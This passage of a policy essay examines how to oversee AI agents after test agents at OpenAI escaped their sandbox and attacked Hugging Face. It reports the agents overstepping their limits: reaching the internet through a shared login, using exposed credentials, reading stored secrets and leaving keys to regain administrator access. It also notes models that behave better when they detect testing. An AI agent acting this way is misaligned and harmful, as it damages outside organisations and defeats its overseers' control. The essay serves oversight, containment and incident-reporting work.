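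Agents from different companies may also affect one another in ways that no single company could predict. SIPRI's researchers compare this to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. In 2025 they found no framework that required or enabled labs to test how their agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from a 2026 workshop, still treats these risks as beyond current frameworks. There is little real-world evidence on this point yet, as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face consisted entirely of OpenAI's agents.

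### The spread of similar abilities

OpenAI expects others to catch up. In August it wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". Other labs already have similar problems with their agents. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

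Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the ability measured. AISI's mid-2026 estimate for cyber ability was four to seven months. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a widely held view that the lag is three to six months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag in general capability was around three months.

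The gap in ability between open and closed models depends on how fast the best models are improving as well as on the lag in months. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model that is *L* months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/4.7). This factor is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for a lag of seven, so open models would be able to complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best closed models can. If progress has sped up since February, the same lag means a larger gap.

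Supporters of open models accept that abilities spread but see this as mostly good. Hugging Face studied the attack with an open-weight model after commercial models had refused to help, and Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Amodei fears that attackers have a built-in advantage. He has said he would not support banning open-weight models, but he wants the government to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release.

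Hugging Face needed a capable model that would carry out its requests, and trusted access to a closed model might have met that need. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access scheme after the attack. Such schemes leave out defenders who haven't been vetted and those who can't send sensitive data to another company, so there is a good case for some open models.

Nobody can recall or monitor a published model, so the protection from one lab's refusals lasts only until an open model of similar ability appears.

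### Agents, servers and victims in different countries

In the GTG-1002 campaign, operators with suspected Chinese backing used an American model against organisations around the world. In 2026, agents entered a government portal in Australia and reportedly hijacked a website in Germany. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took credentials from its servers in four regions. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to analyse the attack.

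Computer crime crossed borders long before AI agents existed, and police forces have dealt with it by cooperating case by case. The largest incident of 2026 hardly needed such cooperation, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI.

Agents mainly change the speed. They took about half a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, while a formal request for evidence from one country to another commonly takes months. Location matters most when the operator's government does not want to help, for example because it supports the campaign. A promise among labs does not bind such an operator, and the victim's own law usually cannot reach them either.

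### Restraint by one party

How much one party's restraint helps depends on the type of harm. With accidents, each lab adds to the total risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one lab makes its own accidents impossible, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. That lab bears the full burden of its precautions, but the total risk drops by only seven percentage points.

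But labs may not be equally dangerous. If one lab has a 30% chance of an accident and the other four have 2% each, the chance of at least one accident is about 35%, and the riskiest lab can cut that to about 8% by eliminating its own risk. The attack on Hugging Face fits this case better. It would probably not have happened in July if OpenAI had kept its tests suspended, whatever its rivals were doing.

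Misuse works differently because an attacker can choose among models. If one lab's model refuses to help and a rival's similarly capable model complies, the refusal barely hinders the attacker. Protection then depends on the most permissive model available, and an open-weight model without refusals is about as permissive as a model can be.

The claim that restraint is useless unless everyone joins in is therefore weakest for the sort of accident that made it popular in 2026, because a lab can always isolate its own tests better, and its competitors' behaviour is no excuse for failing to. The claim is much stronger for misuse. It is also stronger for decisions about how fast to build more capable models, because if one lab waits, others may release the same abilities a few months later.

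### Whether one government would be enough

One objection to this argument is that few companies build the most capable agents, and most of those companies are American. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a database of 67 AI agents, which its author helped to compile, in which 67% of the developers were in the United States and 12% in China. It concludes that efforts to govern agents should focus on the United States, at least at first. The database is from early 2025 and covers agents of every kind, including ones that order groceries. The objection is probably stronger for cyber-capable agents than those percentages suggest, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose agents are known to have broken into other organisations during tests, are both American.

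An American law could set minimum precautions for tests, require labs to share warnings and impose the same limits on all of them, so that no American lab would fall behind another by being careful. The premises differ in how much they require beyond such a law.

| Premise | Who would have to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | The lab's own government | It can make the lab pay for harm or take precautions |
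| Divided view of a campaign | Labs, cloud companies and victims | They hold the records and can share warnings without a treaty |
| Spread of similar abilities | Several states | Developers in more than one country publish capable models |
| Agents and victims in different countries | Several states | The victim's government usually has no power over a foreign operator |
| Cost of restraint by one party | Labs, if all serious rivals agree; otherwise states | A rival that stays outside can undo the effect |

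Cooperation among labs fully solves only the problem of divided knowledge, and it does not solve even that when an attacker runs an open model on private machines, because no lab then has any records.

The American government could remove much of the present risk of accidents on its own, but it has less power over models from abroad. Perrigo cites an Axios report that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using them, including a future victim in Hugging Face's position, but an attacker elsewhere could still download the weights. American regulation would be the most useful single step, but it would protect against misuse only for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. Other countries would also have to depend on decisions they cannot influence, which is a poor position for a government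 that may wait twelve weeks to hear about an intrusion into its own systems.

### Shared responsibility and individual blame

Describing a problem as shared can reduce the blame placed on the party at fault. Delangue's remark about companies working in secret appeared at the end of the post in which OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked his company. In that setting, one company's failure starts to look like a challenge for the whole field. OpenAI's later description of the incident as a warning shot "for us and for the world" has the same effect.

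In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) also objects to talk of agents "going rogue". He and Samir Passi use the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues a task. The term is a useful reminder that somebody granted that freedom and can answer for it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when more companies are involved. An agent may run on one company's model, use another's tools and act through a third's servers, and each company can blame the others' components. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends naming one owner for each agent's behaviour and specifying in contracts what suppliers owe when autonomous behaviour causes harm.

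Collective oversight is compatible with all of this. Airlines share safety findings and submit to outside crash investigators, and each still answers for its own flights. METR wants a similar system for AI, in which companies would log incidents and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. Outside investigators can make it clearer who did what. For example, findings from METR and Redwood Research cast doubt on OpenAI's first explanation of what its agents were trying to achieve.

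The objection succeeds against groups whose members share a cause but have no obligations to one another, and against private settlements. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes Delangue's request for computing power as an alternative to a lawsuit. The $100 million in computing power might help many defenders, but it would not set a rule for the next lab whose agents escape.

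### Incumbents and political control

Calls for coordination may also serve the people who make them. An article summary on the *Hugging Face* page of Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, dismisses Amodei's idea of pacing the frontier as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

Common rules can protect established companies, because a lab with billions of dollars in revenue can afford tests and auditors that would ruin a newcomer. They can also give great power to whoever enforces them. On thezvi's first reading of the FRONTIER Act, small companies would be spared because the full licensing scheme would apply only above very high thresholds of revenue and AI spending. But enforcement would fall to a single political appointee in the Commerce Department. CAISI would have no part in it, and individual American states would permanently lose their power to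 act. If the appointee chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could. This is a serious objection to relying on one authority, and it supports having several that can check on one another.

Critics of coordination have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, and it is buying the largest platform for open ones. Either side's interests are not evidence of how quickly abilities spread or whether victims live abroad, and AISI, which measured the lag, does not sell models.

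It helps to ask whom each proposal would bind. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of their own employees, which binds the two companies themselves. Compulsory testing before release would burden developers of open models most, because they can't correct a model after publishing it, but their models also need the tests most for the same reason. An agreement to slow down together would bind every lab that signed it but also help the leading labs stay ahead, so Stratechery's suspicion applies most strongly to this proposal.

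## What overseeing an agent requires

Oversight means that someone other than an agent's operator can see what the agent does, judge it and force a change. It has seven functions: testing models before use, containing them during tests, reporting incidents, tracing agents to their operators, limiting who may use cyber abilities, investigating failures, and stopping systems. A lab can perform all seven for its own models, but this counts as oversight only if an outsider can check the results and act on them.

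### Testing before use

Testers need to know what a model can do and what it tends to do when a task is very hard or it lacks permission. A model that can take over a network may still stay reliably within its task, while a weaker one may go outside its task at the first obstacle.

Labs have tended to organise their testing around public release. A rule based on release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Rules need to apply from the first time a model uses tools, which can be during training. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May, while they were still in training. OpenAI now plans to test whether its models behave as intended throughout their development and use, including models it never releases.

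Testers also have to decide what they are rating. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that they should rate the model as people will actually use it and revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* This makes sense because the same model can behave very differently with different instructions and surrounding software.

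The main weakness of testing is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than they otherwise would. Testing agents one at a time can also miss what hundreds do together. So although a failed test is good evidence of danger, passing is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe.

### Containment during tests

Testers who want to measure a model's full cyber ability switch off its safeguards, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection. After its agents reached the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI forbade even indirect internet access for high-risk work. Its new rules also require separate virtual machines for code that agents run, with two independent layers of network controls.

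Whether those layers fail independently matters as much as how many there are. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of defeating each of two layers. If the layers fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of defeating both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both depend on the same login service, one flaw in that service can let an agent past both, and the chance may be close to 5%.

Login details need similar care. Many agents could get into Artifactory through OpenAI's shared login. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend giving an agent access only for a specific task and removing it when the task ends.

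Containment rules can also cover the tasks agents are given. Testers could remove impossible tasks or give agents credit for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report in such cases.

Even a good sandbox may not contain the next model. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents escaped in July. A regulator's approval of a sandbox would therefore have to expire when a more capable model arrived.

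### Incident reporting

When the Morris worm spread in November 1988, administrators had no formal way to coordinate their response. Within days, the American defence research agency DARPA funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate responses to major incidents.

A response team for AI agents would need reports from operators as well as victims. Victims of the worm could analyze its code because it was on their own machines, but the victim of an agent has only the traces of its actions. The operator has the agent's instructions and written reasoning.

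Aviation offers a model for getting reluctant people to report. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place, and that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

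Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business has a similar concern about AI. He thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear punishment or a forced shutdown, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker prefers the comparison with product recalls. Companies often know about defects that nobody else can see, so they need both a reason to disclose them and credible consequences if they don't.

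These ideas are compatible if the law protects reporting without excusing the harm. A lab could report that an agent had escaped its sandbox without being fined on the basis of that report, but it would still owe compensation to anyone its agents had harmed. A lab that concealed the escape would face a heavier penalty.

The researchers who proposed the term HACCA in March recommended reporting deadlines, standard categories of incident and protected channels for technical details. They also suggested a clearinghouse to combine reports, because the evidence of one campaign may lie with several cloud companies in several countries. They did not settle who should run it or how long the deadlines should be. A workable set of rules might look like this:

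| Event | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outsider's system | The operator | The system's owner, then the clearinghouse | Owner within hours of discovery, clearinghouse within a day |
| An agent escapes its sandbox but reaches no outsider | The operator | The clearinghouse, in confidence | Within three days |
| An unknown agent attacks a system | The victim or its cloud company | The clearinghouse, which asks labs to search their records | Within a day |
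| An agent exploits an unknown software flaw | The operator | The software's maker | Within a day |

The deadline for the first warning has to be short because agents can spread through a company's systems within hours. That warning needs to list only the affected accounts, the stolen credentials and the addresses the agents used. An explanation can follow weeks later.

OpenAI already met the last deadline in July, when it told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory a day after opening its investigation. Security teams have long-established customs for reporting software flaws, but no comparable custom for reporting that agents have begun to cooperate without permission. Other labs did not get that warning before the attack.

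Fear of liability is the main obstacle to reporting incidents, and legal protection can reduce that fear. But even with legal protection, operators can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a reporting duty is of little use without a duty to monitor.

### Tracing agents to their operators

A victim who can't tell whose agent is attacking doesn't know whom to call. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to that of linking a car to its driver, which number plates and registries solve. Their proposal for agents has three parts:

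- **Identity binding** confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions.
- **Certification** lets someone vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has, and withdraw that assurance later.
- **An agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent and carries its certificates. It applies to a single copy because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently.

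A trusted intermediary could keep the operator's name private and release it only when needed, for example for legal action.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that shops and gathers recommendations across many websites, then malfunctions and floods them with spam. One website can cancel the agent's access and block its address, but the agent can continue elsewhere, and its owner may not be paying attention. If the agent carries an ID, the websites can tell they are dealing with the same agent and warn one another.

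A hostile agent can omit its ID. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people can strip identifying data and may be able to remove watermarks, and that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Websites could turn away agents without an ID, but an agent could then pose as a person, as OpenAI's agents in effect did by using other people's accounts. IDs are therefore mainly useful when an honest operator's agent goes wrong.

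*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its underlying model, so the company supplying the model can search for the canary and identify the customer. Simple canaries use unusual words and worked almost perfectly in experiments where nobody tried to avoid detection. Others carry the signal in the meaning of the text, so it survives rewording. An attacker can still filter out the text, but this makes the agent worse at its task.

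This method could identify the customer in a case like GTG-1002, where the attackers used a lab's own service. It cannot identify an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines, because no supplier sees the text.

Standards bodies have begun to work on agent identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes two early steps: a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the identity work may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Companies do not have to follow NIST's work, but it often influences government purchasing and what supervisors expect.

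The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, started a group on trust and identity in July with the backing of 54 governments. Its work on agents also covers audit records and the ability to suspend an agent. Standards can specify what evidence an agent must leave, but governments have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

### Limiting who may use cyber abilities

Trusted access schemes try to give defenders, but not attackers, a model's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both check users' identities, monitor what they do and can withdraw access, as Biometric Update explains.

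OpenAI's scheme began by taking applications from defenders who wanted fewer restrictions on its publicly available models. Anthropic's began by giving Claude Mythos Preview, which it had held back from general release, to organisations it had selected. Taking applications can reach small defenders that a lab would not think to invite, but the lab has to judge many strangers, some of whom will lie. A selected group is easier to vet and monitor but favours large, well-known organisations.

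Monitoring matters because vetting will sometimes fail. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign within about ten days, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, but that is far too slow if an agent can take over a network in a day.

Each company decides who qualifies and when to suspend them, and no independent body reviews those decisions. Government control can also cause problems. In June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. More precise limits would require Anthropic to collect more personal data.

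A good scheme would publish its criteria, allow appeals and have an emergency route for organisations under attack. It still would not cover open-weight models or what a lab's own agents do during a test.

### Investigation

Investigators need access to the evidence, enough time to check it, and permission to examine the company's decisions. The METR and Redwood investigation had access to the evidence, but not enough time to check it or enough permission to examine the company's decisions.

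Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and say that OpenAI redacted almost nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while their own summary says the period began on 26 June. With either start date, the review left out the agents' first messages and the team that noticed them in May.

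Singh notes that the agreement also excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes would work. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that concern about whether labs would invite future investigations influenced some of its judgements during drafting and redaction.

The main weakness of current investigations is that they depend on an invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators more regular access but could still withdraw it. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about whether a company would invite them again.

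### The power to stop a system

Stopping an agent can mean ending one run, withdrawing a model, cutting off its computing power or removing its software from machines it has broken into. The more drastic steps affect more bystanders and need more legal authority.

OpenAI has changed its rules for ending a run. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They must now pause a test even if they are unsure, whereas in June the staff on call let one continue after confirming the suspicious activity. The company is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

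Someone must also decide when work can restart. Singh recommends that a safety team review the findings of both researchers and security staff, and have the power to refuse a restart. He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers judged technical problems to be manageable so often that those judgements came to seem normal. Repairing Artifactory made it easy to treat the July outage as over.

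Outside a lab, cloud companies can suspend an account, slow the processors it uses or, in an extreme case, cut the power. Governments can go further. The US Justice Department once obtained a warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would give federal officials emergency powers over some AI systems.

None of these powers works reliably on weights that someone has downloaded or stolen. A shutdown command hidden in the model might help, but the developer would have to trigger it without knowing where the model is running and prevent the agent or its new owner from disabling it.

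A proper shutdown has to remove what the agents leave behind, because stopping them may not end the danger, even inside a lab. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found code and encrypted keys that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

### Operators who refuse oversight

Criminals and hostile states will not submit their agents for testing or report their own attacks. The HACCA researchers had such operators largely in mind when they made seven recommendations to governments:

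1. Track what agents can do in realistic conditions and how quickly those abilities spread.
2. Share information about attacks that involve autonomous agents.
3. Pay for research into defensive tools, such as systems that find and patch flaws automatically.
4. Protect critical services first, especially hospitals and utilities that can't afford good security.
5. Make it harder for attackers to obtain models, computing power and money.
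6. Fund research into keeping control of any cyber agents that governments themselves use.
7. Set legal limits on those agents, including senior approval for high-risk operations and a commitment not to use them against civilian targets or nuclear command systems.

The recommendations on defence (3 and 4) are the most dependable because a patched system is safer whoever attacks it. Controls on computing power are more promising against large operations than small ones. Cloud companies often check little more than a customer's payment details, so stricter checks could block some attackers. The researchers expect these checks to matter less if computing power becomes more widespread and agents need less of it. The legal limits depend on governments restraining themselves. The researchers think an outright ban is unlikely to succeed because too many states would want the agents for spying and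 other operations.

### The functions applied to the Hugging Face attack

Some of these functions could have prevented or shortened the attack on Hugging Face, and others would have made no difference.

| Function | Earliest useful date | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before 26 June | Might have revealed the model's habit of probing systems outside its task |
| Containment | 5 July | Could have closed the agents' route to the internet |
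| Reporting | 26 May | Might have warned Hugging Face that agents were using exposed logins |
| Tracing | 16 July | Could have identified OpenAI up to four days sooner, after the attack |
| Access limits | None | No effect on the attack, because the agents belonged to the lab |
| Investigation | 27 June | Could have connected the alarm with what another team saw in May |
| Power to stop | 27 June | Would have paused the test, though not necessarily for long |

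The power to stop the test offered the best early chance of prevention. Under the current rule, staff would have had to pause it after the 27 June alarm if OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe. But a pause would have achieved little if the company had then restarted the test after a narrow repair, as it did on 7 July. Someone also needed the authority and information to refuse the restart.

Better containment could still have worked at that point. OpenAI left the rebuilt Artifactory within the agents' reach and removed it from that research environment after discovering its role in the attack. Removing it two weeks earlier would have closed the route the agents used on 8 July, although they might have found another.

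Reporting could have helped even earlier. On 26 May agents used exposed logins belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository and run a relay for internet traffic on the company's platform. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, but a warning might have led Hugging Face to look for other exposed logins, including those the agents found in July. OpenAI could have given that warning only if the team that noticed the internet access had checked where the agents went.

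Ordinary technical traces identified the attackers. Agent IDs would not have, because the attackers were using other people's accounts and sending traffic through Modal. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account where the agents had stored files, but the two companies did not connect these traces until 20 July. If a clearinghouse had circulated them on 16 July, OpenAI might have found its agents before they took over one of its research clusters on 19 July.

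Less than three hours after the alert, while the tests were still running, agents stole logins and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. A pause within the new 30-minute limit would probably have prevented this.

### A checklist for institutions

No institution needs to perform every function itself, but a complete system of oversight needs a body with the power to do each of them. These questions apply equally to a lab's safety board, a national regulator and an international agency:

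1. **Testing:** Can it test models before they first use tools, including inside the lab, and examine their behaviour as well as their abilities?
2. **Containment:** Can it set rules for dangerous tests and inspect whether testers follow them?
3. **Reporting:** Must operators warn victims within hours, and can they report near misses without the report being used to punish them?
4. **Tracing:** Can it make labs and cloud companies search their records for an unknown agent?
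5. **Access:** Can it review who receives the strongest cyber abilities, and get them quickly to an organisation under attack?
6. **Investigation:** Can it enter without an invitation, examine management decisions and publish findings the company dislikes?
7. **Stopping:** Can it order a pause and refuse a restart, and what can it do about copies on computers outside its jurisdiction?

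## What labs can agree among themselves, and why agreements fail

Labs could provide some of this oversight without waiting for a law, through voluntary coordination, in which companies promise to follow common rules, share information or slow down even though nobody can compel them to. Labs and their employees made a series of such promises and proposals in 2026. By early December the companies had carried out only a small part of them, and none of the arrangements specified a penalty for breaking a promise.

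### What the labs have promised

The oldest current arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about threats to their models and flaws in them, but no outsider checks what they share. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and its partners formed after the Hugging Face attack, promise even less. They share open tools for defence but can still test their own agents however they like.

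On 28 July employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. They want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. None of them promised to slow down, and they disagreed about much else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

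Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also endorsed the letter. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it expects the need to slow down to arise "at some point in the future".

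Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that the time had come to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also answers the old objection that labs would not know what to do with the extra time. In 2023, he says, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

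Under Amodei's plan, each lab would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. They would check that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in this way. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

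On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of protection. Each company promises controls to stop its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and the auditor. None of these limits how fast a company may develop its models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

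| Arrangement | What companies promise | Who checks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | To share information about threats and flaws | No outside body | In operation |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | To share open tools for defence | No outside body | Formed in July |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | Nothing | Nobody | A request to the US government |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | The evaluators | Begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
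| Amodei's limits on the pace of progress | Nothing yet | Evaluators, if labs agree on limits | A proposal |
| White House accord | Controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | First deadlines on 31 December |

### What the companies have done since October

The White House asked a task force of senior officials to follow up on the accord. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

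On 3 December the task force met the six companies and announced deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Two months after the signing, they were still setting dates for the basic steps. None of the deadlines covers publishing the auditors' findings.

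Anthropic has gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced AI more generally. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but his request for a law suggests that he does not expect voluntary promises to be enough.

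The labs found it easier to cooperate on encryption. In early December the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others then backed the government's call for better encryption in a "rare joint statement" (Associated Press, *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems*, 2026). Supporting better encryption doesn't make a lab lose ground to its rivals, as slowing down might.

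### The incentive to continue

Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two labs each decide whether to hold back or continue. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
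| **Lab A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by holding back. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

A penalty can change this. Suppose the labs agree to hold back, and a lab that continues alone must pay a fine *F* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement is now worth 4 − *pF* on average, while keeping it is worth 3. The agreement is stable if *pF* is greater than 1. The chance of detection must exceed one half if the fine is 2, but only one tenth if the fine is 10. A fine of 1 is not quite enough even if detection is certain.

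Even with the fine, both labs continuing is also a stable outcome. If B continues, A still gets 1 by holding back and 2 by continuing, so A needs some assurance about what B will do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), and continuing is worth (4 − *pF*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *pFq* is greater than 1. With a fine of 2 and a 75% chance of detection, A must be more than two-thirds confident that B will hold back.

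Embedded evaluators can make detection more likely, and public statements can raise confidence. In comments in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, sees the July letter mainly as a way for labs to learn that their rivals might also be willing to stop. Protesters want the labs' chief executives to go further and formally promise to pause if everyone else does. Such a promise looks safe because no lab would have to stop alone, but it only works if the labs can tell whether the others have really stopped.

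The penalty is the hardest part to supply by agreement. A lab that catches its rival cheating can start again itself, which takes away some of the rival's gain, but by then the rival may be well ahead. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. A lab that ignored the accord might therefore do worse in court after an accident, but that penalty is uncertain and distant. Congress could set a clearer one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is adding audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

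Amodei thinks competition can also reward restraint. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but argues that Anthropic's race to build advanced AI also pushes its rivals to race. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators supports Amodei's view. But evaluators do little to slow a lab down, so it doesn't show that rivals would copy restraint that would slow them down more.

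Real labs also differ in what they would gain from an agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would help the leader stay ahead. If a lab further behind valued joint restraint at only 2 in the example, a fine of 2 would not hold it to the agreement even if detection were certain.

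### How well the model fits events

Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 fits the model. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. A new version of its safety policy took effect on 24 February without that promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise could have left Anthropic with the worst payoff in the table. The exception for a large lead also fits the model, because a company that is far ahead loses less by waiting.

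OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer without waiting for an agreement, which the model does not predict. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This is an important part of its training, in which an AI model learns from rewards for its performance. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

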